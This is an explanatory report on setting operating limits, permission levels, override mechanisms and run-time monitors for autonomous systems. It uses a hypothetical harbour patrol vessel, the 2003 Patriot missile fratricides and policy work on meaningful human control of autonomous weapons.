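A commanding officer who needs to use equipment outside its safety case should hold a formal written dispensation from the chain of command or from the operating duty holder, the officer responsible for the safety of the activity. The harbour commander who extended a daytime patrol into the night had no dispensation. If the commander had asked for one, someone would have had to state what was known about the classifier's performance after dark.

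Limits also have to reach the people who work with them. The UK Ministry of Defence grades one of its organisations "limited", the second-lowest of four grades, if it has defined operating limits but does not communicate them well and on time.

### The moral operational design domain

A machine can stay within its technical limits and still do something that people should not accept, so some researchers add a moral operational design domain. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines this as the conditions in which a system, given its design, will operate in a way people consider morally acceptable.

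Their example is Goalkeeper, a shipboard gun. Crews use its autonomous mode only in open waters and against fast incoming missiles, where targets are easy to identify and falling debris does less harm. An army could allow armed ground robots on an open battlefield and ban them in towns. Some systems can do great harm and behave too unpredictably, so their domain may be empty, which amounts to a ban. The researchers prefer this approach to banning a whole technology, because a blanket ban could expose soldiers to fire that a robot could have faced instead.

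*Meaningful human control* (2021) lists four properties that a system under human control should have. The first is an explicit moral domain, with an AI that keeps to its boundaries. The paper treats the four properties as necessary but not sufficient. A team could write a careful moral domain and still lack control, for example because the operator misunderstands what the machine is doing.

The definition does not specify who decides what is acceptable. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend working through scenarios, including some in which things go wrong, with military personnel, ethicists and representatives of civilians. But two such groups could define different domains for the same boat.

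The exercise is still useful because it brings up limits that a technical test would miss. The harbour vessel's cameras can look into the flats along the quay all night, and may do so very well. A group that included residents would probably forbid this, and the team could then write a limit that engineers can build, requiring the software to blank out everything above the quay wall before it stores a picture.

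### From hazards to bounds

Once the domain is defined, the team asks what could go wrong inside it and at its edges. The UK Ministry of Defence requires an analysis of the hazards that using AI introduces. The engineers responsible for the safety of the whole system are told of any new hazards and write requirements to address them.

Suppose the harbour vessel's classifier was trained on very few pictures of kayaks. It labels a kayak "driftwood", the tracker drops the object as unimportant, and the route planner steers through it, although no component has broken down. A written requirement could oblige the route planner to avoid every floating object as if a person were aboard, whatever its label. The classifier may still mislabel the kayak, but the label would no longer affect the route.

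Other hazards call for bounds. In JSP 936 the ministry says that these may be geospatial, temporal or functional. For the harbour vessel (with illustrative numbers):

- a geospatial bound keeps it inside the basin and 100 metres from the ferry pier;
- a temporal bound allows patrols only in daylight, and ends each one after six hours unless somebody renews it;
- a functional bound caps its speed at 10 metres a second and disables its towing hook.

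A good bound lets the team limit harm without predicting the software's choices. Nobody can prove that a route planner will never choose a bad route. But if a governor on the engine holds the vessel to 5 metres a second near swimmers, a collision there involves about 85 per cent less energy than one at its full 25 knots (about 13 metres a second), because energy rises with the square of speed. This limit depends on the governor working, which is much easier to test than the planner.

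### The SIPRI and ICRC limits

Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020), in *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, set out a broader scheme for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). Their starting point is that the surroundings trigger an autonomous weapon. The person who switches it on does not know exactly what it will strike, when or where. Limits have to make up for that uncertainty, and they can apply to:

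- the weapon's parameters, such as the type of target, the area and duration of the search, the number and type of munitions, and a rule for stopping or returning if it leaves its bounds or malfunctions;
- the environment, for example through an exclusion zone at sea, or barriers and warning signs on land, to keep civilians away;
- human-machine interaction, so that a trained person supervises the weapon and can intervene.

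The three bounds in JSP 936 all restrict the machine, so they fit under the first heading. A team that stopped there could miss the cheaper solution of changing the harbour. A commander with the power to close the basin to swimmers during patrols can remove a hazard that the classifier handles badly. Buoys that mark a ferry lane make the other traffic easier to predict.

But changing the surroundings also has limits. Boulanin and colleagues warn that it is difficult to reliably keep civilians out of populated places. Even where civilians are kept out, the people who use a weapon must still make the judgements that the law of armed conflict requires.

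In June 2019, the researchers discussed fictional scenarios on land, at sea and in the air with experts in Stockholm to test how these limits combine. They concluded that no single mix fits every case, but that most foreseeable uses need all three. If an enemy jams the radio link, the supervisor can no longer intervene, so the weapon needs narrower targets and a reliable rule for stopping. A weapon that operates for longer also needs tighter limits, because civilians may arrive or soldiers may surrender.

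For weapons aimed at people, they thought a human would probably have to supervise the weapon or control it directly in all circumstances. For weapons aimed at objects, they thought tight parameters and a controlled area might sometimes be enough. These conclusions come from expert discussion and legal reasoning, not from trials. They work well as a checklist, but a team cannot use them to estimate how much each limit improves safety.

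### Giving each function a permission level

Bounds do not settle whether a person must agree before the machine acts. Building on work by Amoroso and colleagues, Boulanin and colleagues describe four degrees of human involvement in choosing a target:

| Degree | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carries out the person's choice | Deliberates before every use of force |
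| 2 | Offers a list of targets | Chooses from the list |
| 3 | Selects a target | Approves or refuses |
| 4 | Selects a target and attacks it | May veto or cancel |

The same grades work for unarmed functions, such as sending a warning. The largest practical difference is between degrees 3 and 4. If the operator does not respond, a system at degree 3 waits, while one at degree 4 acts. The written entry should therefore specify what happens when nobody answers.

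The document should also specify what the operator sees and how long she has to decide. An operator who has three seconds and sees only a coloured dot exercises little judgement. Boulanin and colleagues point out that if people rubber-stamp the machine's calculation at degrees 2 and 3, the weapon is in effect autonomous.

Requiring approval for every action is not a good solution either, because it could overload the operator. Van Diggelen and colleagues had eight soldiers carry out a simulated search mission with robots while walking on a treadmill in virtual reality. Several said that control mattered but should not add to their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. One simulation with eight people cannot show how many approvals an operator can handle, but the complaint is plausible, and the researchers made a lower communication load a requirement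 for their next design.

One way to reduce that load is to make decisions before the mission. In another of their examples, a person decides before take-off that a surveillance drone may not fly low over civilians, and the drone follows that rule without further human input. People have more time to think in advance, but they know less about what the drone will encounter.

British researchers faced a similar choice in fast jets. Their Cognitive Cockpit project is associated with a scheme called PACT, for Pilot Authorisation and Control of Tasks. *From Safety Net to Augmented Cognition*, a 2002 paper by Taylor, Brown and Dickson, explains that earlier researchers had proposed a "safety net" that would take over from an incapacitated pilot, but the need to override the pilot's authority "proved hard to sell". The project instead sought a small set of levels of automation that pilots could easily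 understand and control. Pilots could delegate tasks to the computer under plans they had agreed, while keeping executive control of critical functions.

The difficult case is a pilot who does not know that he needs help. Spatial disorientation, a false sense of the aircraft's position or motion, accounted for 20.2 per cent of the US Air Force's most serious accidents from 1991 to 2000, according to a study that Taylor and colleagues cite. A pilot in that state may see no reason to approve a recovery. Agreeing to it before the flight avoids this problem, because he is then fit to give permission. But the evidence for this use is thin. The project demonstrated computer help with rerouting around a threat under heavy workload, but the argument about disorientation was based on a storyboard exercise.

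### The harbour vessel's permissions

The team might write the following table for the harbour vessel. Its entries are illustrative and apply only by day, with visibility of at least 2 kilometres.

| Function | Unaided | Only if the operator approves | Never | Who may widen the entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol | Plan a route and steer inside the basin at up to 10 m/s | Go within 100 m of the ferry pier | Enter the public channel; block another boat | Risk owner, after new trials |
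| Detect and track | Track any boat by radar and camera | Move within 50 m of a boat for a better view | Record the inside of homes or cabins | Risk owner, after legal advice |
| Identify | Attach a label and a confidence score | Change a label that the operator has set | Label anyone "hostile" | Risk owner, after new tests |
| Warn | Flash a light; play a recorded safety message | Ask a boat to turn away | Threaten force | Commander, within the law and the approved use |
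| Report | Send position, picture and label to the watch room | Send them to the crewed patrol boat | Alert armed personnel directly | Commander, with the risk owner's agreement |

The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to analyse how they divide functions between people and AI in every mode, partly to support the safety case and any legal review. A table like this gives reviewers something specific to challenge. They might ask why the vessel needs approval to approach a boat but not to shine a light at it, even though the light could dazzle a skipper at close range.

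The last column matters because people tend to loosen limits under pressure. Under a sensible rule, the operator may narrow any permission at once, but only the named person may widen it. An operator who withdraws permission to steer while a ferry is approaching leaves the vessel drifting in the ferry's path, so the record must also specify what the vessel does next. Each entry needs a date, a reason and the evidence behind it, so that the next risk owner can tell whether "50 metres" came from a trial or a guess.

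### How far inside the legal boundary?

"Never enter the public channel" describes the result the team wants. A boat that starts to brake at the edge of the channel will end up in it. The team must therefore set the software's limit short of the legal boundary, by enough distance to allow for delay, braking and error.

Suppose that the vessel is heading straight for the boundary at 10 metres a second. Its software takes 2 seconds to notice and react, during which it travels 20 metres. It then slows at 0.5 metres per second squared. The braking distance is the speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 100 metres. Its measured position may also be wrong by up to 15 metres. With v for speed, t for delay, a for deceleration and e for position error:

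```
margin = v × t + v² ÷ (2 × a) + e
       = 10 × 2 + 10² ÷ (2 × 0.5) + 15
       = 20 + 100 + 15
       = 135 metres
```

Braking accounts for most of the margin, and it grows with the square of speed. The speed limit therefore determines how much of the basin the vessel can patrol. If the team applies the same margin on all four sides of the 3-by-2-kilometre basin, the results are:

| Top speed | Margin | Share of the basin left to patrol |
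|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 50 m | 92% |
| 10 m/s | 135 m | 79% |
| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 206 m | 68% |

A slower vessel can patrol more of the harbour, though it takes longer to reach an intruder. The team could also vary the speed limit, setting it to 10 metres a second in the middle and 5 near the edges.

The calculation leaves out the tide. Stopping from 10 metres a second takes 22 seconds, including the delay. If the water is moving towards the boundary at 1 metre a second, it carries the vessel another 22 metres in that time, so the margin becomes 157 metres. The vessel will still drift once it has stopped relative to the water, so it has to hold its position under power. The 15 metres must also be the worst error the team is prepared to plan for. If it is only the typical error, the vessel will sometimes cross the line while its software records that it stayed inside.

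Time limits also need margins. If the vessel's authority ends at 18:00 and it may be 3 kilometres from its berth, it must head back by 17:50 to arrive in time at 5 metres a second. Directive 3000.09 similarly requires weapons to finish an engagement within the intended time and area. Keeping a vessel behind its software line when satellite navigation fails is a separate engineering task.

### How written limits fail

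A limit can fail because it uses a word that no sensor can measure. Cameras and radar can measure size, speed, heat and shape, but "suspicious", "civilian" and "hostile" are judgments that people make from these and much other information. A rule that a drone may not fly low over civilians is hard to apply because the drone's software has to determine whether the people below are civilians. A limit that covers all people is easier to apply because the software has to detect people but not judge who they are.

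The problem is worse for weapons, because legal protection depends on what people are doing. Boulanin and colleagues note that designers can build a target profile from heat, weight, speed, electronic emissions or images. But a soldier who surrenders gains protection at once, even though his heat and weight stay the same. They conclude that technical profiles alone are not an effective safeguard.

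Other limits specify an area but not what the system may act on inside it. An order to "engage vehicles inside this square" may be sound when planners draw the square around an enemy depot. But an ambulance may drive in an hour later, and the weapon could attack it while still following the order. Unarmed systems can cause harm in the same way, since the harbour vessel can stay inside its basin and still run over a kayak. Every limit on area therefore needs a matching limit on what the system may act on there.

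The vessel also has to react at a greater distance when an object is moving towards it. It needs 135 metres to stop short of a fixed line. If a ferry is coming straight at it at 5 metres a second, the ferry covers 110 metres in the same 22 seconds. To stop before they meet, the vessel would have to react at 245 metres, plus an allowance for error in the ferry's measured position, and it would then still have to move out of the ferry's way.

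Sensible limits can also combine to produce behaviour that nobody intended. Suppose the team tells the vessel to stay inside the basin, to remain at least 50 metres from other boats, and to stay within 200 metres of any unidentified boat so that its camera can see it. An unidentified skiff leaves through the harbour mouth and anchors just outside. The vessel follows as far as the basin's boundary and waits in the middle of the entrance. This complies with all three instructions but blocks the harbour, which the vessel's permissions forbid.

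The UK Ministry of Defence requires teams to consider such effects between systems, including failures that cascade from one to another. Two patrol vessels with the same instructions could block the entrance more thoroughly than one. Reading the document line by line will rarely reveal these problems, because each line is reasonable. Teams can look for them by testing all the limits together in simulations with awkward traffic. They can also rank the limits in advance. Here, keeping the entrance clear should come before keeping the skiff in view.

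### Can software check rules of engagement?

The problem of unmeasurable words is most serious in rules of engagement. JSP 936 mentions these rules only in passing, saying that integrating AI may require teams to assess its effect on them. It does not explain how to turn the rules into code.

Some parts translate easily. Software can check whether a boat is inside a zone, whether the time is after sunset, whether a place is on a list of protected sites, and whether an officer has given approval. Suppose, though, that the harbour commander's order is to "warn any boat that approaches a moored warship without good reason". An engineer might write that the vessel should issue a warning if a boat:

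- is within 300 metres of the warship;
- has been closing at more than 2 metres a second for at least 10 seconds;
- is not on the list of expected arrivals.

Software can test all these conditions, and the rule is consistent and easy to audit. But the rule replaces "without good reason" with "not on the list". If a yacht's skipper has collapsed at the wheel, the yacht meets the conditions and the system sends it a warning when it needs a lifeboat. An intruder paddling in at 1 metre a second is too slow to trigger the rule at all. Anyone who learns the thresholds can plan around them, which is harder to do with an experienced sailor on watch.

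The translation also moves a decision from the commander to the engineer, whose choice of 300 metres settles what the commander meant by "approaches". Van Diggelen and colleagues describe a spectrum between a machine that carries out a human decision and one that makes the decision itself. A guided torpedo sent at a particular ship is near the first end. An uncrewed boat that attacks whatever it classifies as a threat is much nearer the other, because its software largely determines what counts as a threat. The commander and a legal adviser should therefore approve the thresholds as well as the sentence they replace.

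Even a perfect translation might not satisfy the law of armed conflict. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, find that the law does not specify in general how much human involvement it requires. Some may read it as concerned only with effects, so that any mix of people and machines is acceptable if the results are lawful. Others may read it as also requiring people to make certain judgements themselves. Accurate enough checks could replace a human decision on the first reading, but no checks could on the second.

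The three researchers argue that, on either reading, people must be able to foresee a weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them to those responsible. Machine-checkable rules help most with tracing, because the software can log which condition it tested and what value it found. They help limit effects when the conditions are physical, such as distance or time. They do less for foresight, since a log cannot alert planners to something they did not think of, such as an ambulance.

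Such rules are therefore easiest to defend when used as a veto. If any check fails, the software may not act. If every check passes, a person still decides whether the action fits the purpose of the order. This keeps the reliable part of the translation and leaves phrases such as "good reason" and "hostile intent" to someone who can be asked to explain her decision. But a wrong veto also does harm. It may delay a warning from the harbour vessel by half a minute, or stop the only defence fast enough to protect a ship under missile attack.

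## Building in human override

Under the harbour vessel's written permissions, some actions need the operator's approval. She also needs to be able to refuse an action the vessel has announced, stop one it has begun, and bring the vessel home. These are all forms of override, which means any way for a person to stop, veto, redirect or take over what an autonomous system is doing. An override works only if the operator can tell that something is wrong and her command arrives in time.

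### Five forms of override

A system that requires approval before action proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A system subject to a veto announces what it will do and goes ahead after a set time unless somebody refuses. An abort stops an action already under way. A recall ends the mission and brings the system back. A manual takeover lets a person steer the machine directly.

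The harbour vessel could use all five, with these illustrative requirements:

| Form and example | The operator must see | She must know | She must be able to | If no answer comes, the vessel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval: asking a skiff to turn away | The skiff, its track and the proposed message | Whether the skiff may be there; how often the label is wrong | Approve or refuse that one message | Sends nothing and keeps tracking |
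| Veto: moving to a new patrol line in 20 seconds | The new route and a countdown | What traffic to expect there | Refuse before the countdown ends | Moves |
| Abort: stopping in the middle of a run | Position, speed and nearby objects | The stopping distance, and whom a stopped vessel would block | Press one button that works in every mode | Finishes the run within its bounds |
| Recall: ending the patrol early | Position, fuel and the route home | Whether the route and berth are clear | Order a return, or choose another refuge | Patrols until its authority expires, then returns |
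| Takeover: steering around a drifting barge | Live video, heading and the link delay | How the vessel handles, and who has control | Steer, change speed and hand control back | Keeps control, slows down and holds position clear of traffic |

A human veto suits actions that do little harm if they turn out to be wrong, such as a change of patrol line, which is easy to reverse. An autonomous vessel should wait for human approval before asking a skiff to turn away, because the request could send the skiff onto rocks.

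The effect of an abort depends on the action being aborted. The searchlight goes off at once, but the vessel needs 100 metres to stop when travelling at 10 metres a second. Many weapons cannot be stopped after release.

The hardest part of a human takeover is the handover. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of a car that suddenly returns control to its driver in difficult traffic. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to help, but is blamed for the bad design. The harbour vessel should therefore slow down before it requests help, because at 10 metres a second with a 2-second delay, it is up to 20 metres from where it appears on the operator's screen. It should also keep control until the operator confirms that she has it.

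### The time budget

Suppose that the vessel is travelling at 10 metres a second when a swimmer appears ahead. It takes 4 seconds for the software to notice the swimmer and for the alarm to get the operator's attention. She takes 6 seconds to look, decide and press stop. The radio link adds 2 seconds in all, and then the vessel has to brake. (These times are illustrative.)

```
alert      4 s × 10 m/s       =  40 m
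decision   6 s × 10 m/s       =  60 m
link       2 s × 10 m/s       =  20 m
braking    10² ÷ (2 × 0.5)    = 100 m
total                         = 220 m
```

If the sensors first detect the swimmer at 150 metres, the vessel must brake without waiting for the operator. When her command arrives, the vessel has 30 metres left, and even with full braking it hits the swimmer at about 8.4 metres a second. An automatic rule that starts braking 2 seconds after detection stops the vessel in 120 metres, 30 metres short of the swimmer.

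The same sum at other speeds shows when a person can help:

| Speed | Distance needed with operator override | Distance needed with automatic braking | What prevents a collision at 150 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 85 m | 35 m | Either |
| 7.5 m/s | 146 m | 71 m | Either, but the operator only just |
| 10 m/s | 220 m | 120 m | Automatic braking only |
| 12.9 m/s (25 knots) | 321 m | 192 m | Neither |

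A team can slow the vessel down so that the operator is able to prevent collisions. At 25 knots (about 13 metres a second), even automatic braking is too late, which is another reason for the 10-metre-a-second limit on unaided patrols.

These distances are for a stationary hazard. For a ferry approaching at 5 metres a second, the operator's 220 metres would become 380.

The 6-second decision time needs the most scrutiny. If it is the median in drills, the operator will take longer half the time. The team should plan for a slow response, such as the time she beats in 95 of 100 drills. If that is 15 seconds, the distance rises from 220 to 310 metres.

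The budget also depends on her being free to answer. Suppose she supervises four vessels, each of which raises an alert every 5 minutes on average, and each alert takes her 30 seconds. The other three vessels occupy her for about 90 seconds in every 300, so roughly three in ten of the fourth vessel's alerts have to wait. Those alerts would wait about 15 seconds on average, during which a vessel moving at 10 metres a second travels 150 metres. One person might be able to approve routes comfortably for four vessels but be unable to prevent any of them from colliding.

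Automatic braking has drawbacks too. The vessel will sometimes stop for foam or a gull, and a stopped vessel may be in a ferry's way. The operator should be able to restart it once she has checked the scene, but she should not be able to switch the rule off just because it is a nuisance.

### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. Patriot is a ground-based system that detects and classifies objects in the air and fires missiles at them. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), its crews had three of the forms of override described above. In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator approves. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In both modes, the operator can abort a missile in flight. Hawley, a US Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot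 since the late 1970s, later led the Army's efforts to improve Patriot operators' vigilance.

The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait on the night of 22 March. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry. As the Tornado began its descent, a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar screen indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, was coming straight at them. The battery sent the aircraft an identification friend or foe (IFF) query, which friendly aircraft answer automatically, but received no reply. The crew had about one minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence.

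A minute is five times the 12 seconds in the harbour vessel's budget, but the Patriot crew did not have the information to use it well. The Tornado's IFF had a fault that its own crew did not know about, and the battery had not loaded the codes for a simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and lacked information about the wider airspace. Patriot's computer also used very broad criteria to identify anti-radiation missiles, based on missiles from around the world rather than the ones Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado met them.

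The British board found that crews learned to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, and that their training had not focused on spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators blamed the failed IFF for the misidentification and found that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement. The board agreed that the crew had complied with the rules, but counted those rules among the causes because they did not protect a friendly aircraft that the computer had misclassified.

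The second aircraft was a US Navy F/A-18, shot down near Karbala on 2 April. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (The Washington Post, 2004) reports US Central Command's account. One battery mistook the jet for an Iraqi missile and told a command centre, which made the same mistake. Seconds later a second battery also reported a missile, apparently heading for that battery and the unit it was defending. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile". The command centre then ordered the launch of two missiles.

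Hawley describes the order differently. After the Tornado was lost, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that they could take a second look before Patriot fired. When the false track appeared, the director at the command centre gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare them. But the batteries were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher fires at once. Central Command's account is that people decided to fire based on bad information, whereas Hawley's is that the director did not intend to fire at all. The two accounts are not enough to establish which is right, and Hawley had argued against the automatic mode since 1992, so he had a view to defend. But he explains in detail how an order to prepare the launchers could have led to a launch.

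The harbour vessel could have the same fault. Suppose the operator pauses it while it is about to play a warning to a skiff. If "resume" also releases the waiting message, she may send a warning when she only meant to restart the patrol. A pause should therefore cancel everything in the queue, and each button should do one thing in every mode.

### What the inquiries recommended

The British board made 12 recommendations. Those in the published summary include research into how the Tornado's IFF fails and closer coordination between airspace planners and those who run operations. The senior officer who reviewed the board's work added an IFF check after every take-off and a cockpit warning for every type of IFF failure. These measures would help others recognise an aircraft. The board could not redesign an American weapon, so it sent its findings to the American investigators and asked British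 liaison officers to follow up.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defense secretary, reviewed Patriot and recommended more operator involvement and control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also wanted better IFF and better data sharing between air defence systems. But it judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. A slower system might have saved the airmen but might also have let a missile through.

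The board's figures also show why a missile symbol deserved some doubt. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days. If, for illustration, a system wrongly labelled one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would produce 41 false labels alongside nine correct ones, so 82 per cent of its missile labels would be wrong. If the same system faced many missiles and few friendly aircraft, nearly all its missile labels would be right. An operator who knows only that the software is "99.9 per cent accurate" cannot tell these situations apart.

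### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, also cite research finding that people often overestimate or underestimate what a machine can do.

The Patriot cases fit this description, but they do not separate the bias from other causes. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado trusted the computer partly because the US Army had trained them to, and the rules allowed them to fire. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Patriot with Aegis, the US Navy's combat system, and treats training, processes and policies as factors in the bias. On that view, an organisation can partly correct it. The two shootings also do not show how often operators accept a wrong label, because nobody holds an inquiry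 into false alarms that a crew catches. A navy would have to measure this with its own operators, for example by planting wrong labels in exercises and counting how many they notice.

Agreement between machines can make the bias worse. If two sensors each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time for unrelated reasons, both will do so at once only once in 10,000 times. If the same interference causes the false alarms in both, they may coincide nearly once in 100 times. Hawley attributes the false track before the F/A-18 shooting to electromagnetic interference, though Central Command did not explain it in its summary. The harbour operator gains little from a second label by the same classifier. A call to the ferry office or a look through binoculars is better evidence because it cannot fail for the same reasons as the classifier.

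Boredom is a separate problem. After the shootings, an American general asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023) suggests that a slow system should compress uneventful hours into a short account and call for attention when something changes or is unclear. Its example is the Bluebottle, an uncrewed Australian surveillance vessel that switches from autonomous to remote operation when a person needs to oversee collision avoidance. This is workable at low speed. At 2 metres a second, the harbour vessel travels only 28 metres during the full 12 seconds allowed and the braking that follows.

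After 25 years' experience with Patriot, the US Army was backing away from the system's fully automatic mode, according to Hawley in *Controlling armed robots*. He thought the core problem was that the software could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and that poor crew training made this worse.

### Is control possible without live supervision?

Many people hold that a system is under human control only if someone can intervene while it acts. Devitt reports that the International Committee of the Red Cross wants effective supervision of autonomous weapons, with timely intervention and deactivation. Human Rights Watch has argued that people should control individual attacks as well as overall operations. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the American advocacy group ARI, calls on Congress to require a minimum of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force. ARI accepts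 that autonomy is valuable when decisions are fast or communications fail, but argues that these are also the situations in which AI's fragility is most dangerous.

ARI adds that automation bias is strongest in those conditions. This is a good reason to distrust the machine, but it also weakens the case for relying on a person to approve its actions. If the operator is likely to agree with whatever appears on the screen, a law requiring her approval will prevent few mistakes.

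Wood (2026) argues that limits set beforehand can be enough. He objects that a rule requiring direct control of every attack would forbid missile defences that have been in use for decades. His example is an anti-tank weapon that can distinguish tanks from cars but not from heavy farm machinery. A commander can keep it away from farmland, or use it at night when farmers are unlikely to be in the fields. The commander has then chosen what the weapon can encounter, even though nobody watches the attack. Wood assumes that commanders act in good faith and know the weapon's weaknesses, and he excludes weapons that keep learning during use.

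Experience with human shooters partly supports him. CNA (2018), an American research organisation, describes soldiers who mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for armed men, and a sniper who mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. CNA considers it more successful to make some decisions earlier, so that operators have fewer to make under pressure. That does not show that an unsupervised machine would do better, because people were still present to notice what the planners had missed.

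### Advance control directives

Devitt proposes an advance control directive, a formal way to make decisions beforehand for systems that will be out of contact or will act too fast or too slowly for people to follow. The idea comes from medicine, where patients write down which treatments they would accept if they later became unable to decide.

A commander would prepare the directive with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators. They would run the mission repeatedly in simulation, slowing down fast systems and speeding up slow ones so that people could judge each decision. The directive would describe the system and its operating conditions, the missions it may carry out, the legal limits, the commander's goals and attitude to risk, who is responsible for what, and the records the system must keep. Devitt lists rescue robots in collapsed mines and torpedoes sent to disable a ship among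 the less controversial uses. She argues that a justified weapon should have such a directive, but not that any particular weapon is justified.

Devitt acknowledges a wealth of evidence that advance care directives fail to improve the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition changes in ways that nobody discussed. She replies that a machine, unlike a patient, can be restricted to a few functions that people can plan for, and will not change its mind. That is true, but the machine's surroundings can still change. She also argues that a commander who signs after receiving only part of the relevant information cannot properly be held responsible. This puts a heavy duty on the suppliers and testers who know the system's faults.

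### A lost link and a changed scene

Suppose Wood's anti-tank weapon loses its radio link. If control requires that someone be able to intervene, the weapon must stop, and an enemy with a jammer can protect every tank in the area. If limits set beforehand are enough, the weapon continues. Live supervision also needs a rule set in advance, because somebody has to decide before launch what the weapon does when the link fails.

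Now suppose the link works, but a farmer goes out at night to save his harvest from forecast rain. The commander assumed the fields would be empty, and the weapon cannot tell the farmer's combine from a tank. A supervisor could abort the attack if she learned about the farmer. But the weapon senses radar reflections, sound and vibration, and in that data the combine may look to her just like a tank. She needs a camera, or a phone call from someone nearby. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado could have held their fire, but nothing in front of them showed that the aircraft was friendly.

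Wood argues that the commander controls the weapon and must answer for where and when she used it. He compares the weapon to a thermostat that keeps a room cool on the day a sick colleague visits. The owner still controls the thermostat and is to blame for forgetting to change it. But holding the commander responsible does not protect the farmer. The two sides partly mean different things by control. Wood mainly wants the weapon's actions to follow from a person's decisions, so that she can answer for them. Those who demand live supervision also want somebody to be able to stop a mistake before it kills someone.

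If a system loses its link and the scene then changes, neither a supervisor nor a well-written directive is likely to help, unless the drafters thought of that particular change. Shorter missions do help. Suppose that something important and unforeseen happens in an area once every 50 hours on average. The chance of at least one such event is about 11 per cent in six hours, but only 2 per cent in one hour. (These figures are illustrative, and assume that such events occur independently and at a steady rate.)

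Requiring live supervision for every action is therefore too strict, since it would rule out the fast defences that work best without it. But where people are likely to enter the area and there is time to look, advance limits are a poor substitute for someone who can see them and stop the system. Most systems need both advance limits and live supervision. Van Diggelen and colleagues also conclude this, and would have people make decisions early where possible and adjust them during the mission. What a system may do out of contact should depend on how much harm it could cause if the scene changed and nobody knew.

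### When should the operator intervene?

Firlej and Taeihagh argue that American policy provides for human override of autonomous weapons but gives no specific guidelines on how people should use it. They imagine a weapon that starts attacking beyond its intended targets while an enemy's autonomous weapon is also attacking. The operator has very little time to veto the attack, and if she stops her weapon, the enemy's will continue. Firlej and Taeihagh ask which legal, ethical and technical criteria she should use to decide.

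Their criticism concerns the 2012 edition of Directive 3000.09. The 2023 edition, as Wood quotes it, requires weapons that trained operators can readily understand, clear feedback on the weapon's status, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Those provisions help an operator stop a weapon but do not specify when she should. Leaving this out of a general policy is defensible, because the right moment differs between a ship's gun and a loitering drone. More detailed instructions may also exist in rules of engagement, which Firlej and Taeihagh could not examine because many are classified. But somebody still has to write the criteria for each weapon, and an approver can ask to see them.

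For the harbour vessel, they could fit on a card (the thresholds are illustrative):

- Abort if a person is in the water within 300 metres of the vessel, or if the live picture freezes while it is moving.
- Recall it if visibility is likely to fall below 2 kilometres within the hour, or if alerts are waiting that nobody has time to read.
- Take over only below 3 metres a second, and only after the vessel has confirmed who has control.
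- If in doubt, abort first and investigate afterwards, unless stopping would leave the vessel in another boat's path. In that case, redirect it.

The commander should also promise not to punish an operator for an unnecessary stop made in good faith. Devitt warns that people who feel unable to cope may avoid intervening, even when things seem to be going badly, so that nobody can blame them. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended reprimanding the director in the F/A-18 case for not aborting the missiles in flight, though Central Command later said no disciplinary action was warranted. Hawley thought the board was judging with hindsight. It is fair to blame an operator for failing to override only if drills have shown that a trained person with the same screen and the same time would usually have managed it.

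## Holding the system to its limits when sensors or links fail

The harbour operator can abort a run only if her command reaches the vessel in time. If the radio link fails, or a hazard appears too close for her to react, equipment on board has to keep the vessel within its limits. Engineers usually do this with a small, well-tested program that checks what the complex software is about to do and switches to a safe fallback before the machine crosses a limit. They call this run-time assurance because the checks take place while the machine is running.

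### A simple monitor for a complex controller

The best-known form of run-time assurance is the Simplex architecture. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and colleagues. On the harbour vessel, the design would have four parts:

- the route planner, which is too complex for anyone to verify fully;
- a monitor, which reads the vessel's position and speed and the planner's next command;
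- a fallback controller, which can only brake and hold position;
- a switch, which passes either the planner's commands or the fallback's to the engine and rudder.

The team has to prove that the monitor, fallback and switch work, but not that the planner does. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) point out in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that this proof gets no harder as the main controller, here the planner, grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller. This is an advantage when a supplier updates the software every few weeks. But the team still needs some confidence in the planner. If it headed for the boundary every few minutes, the vessel would never cross but would spend much of the day braking.

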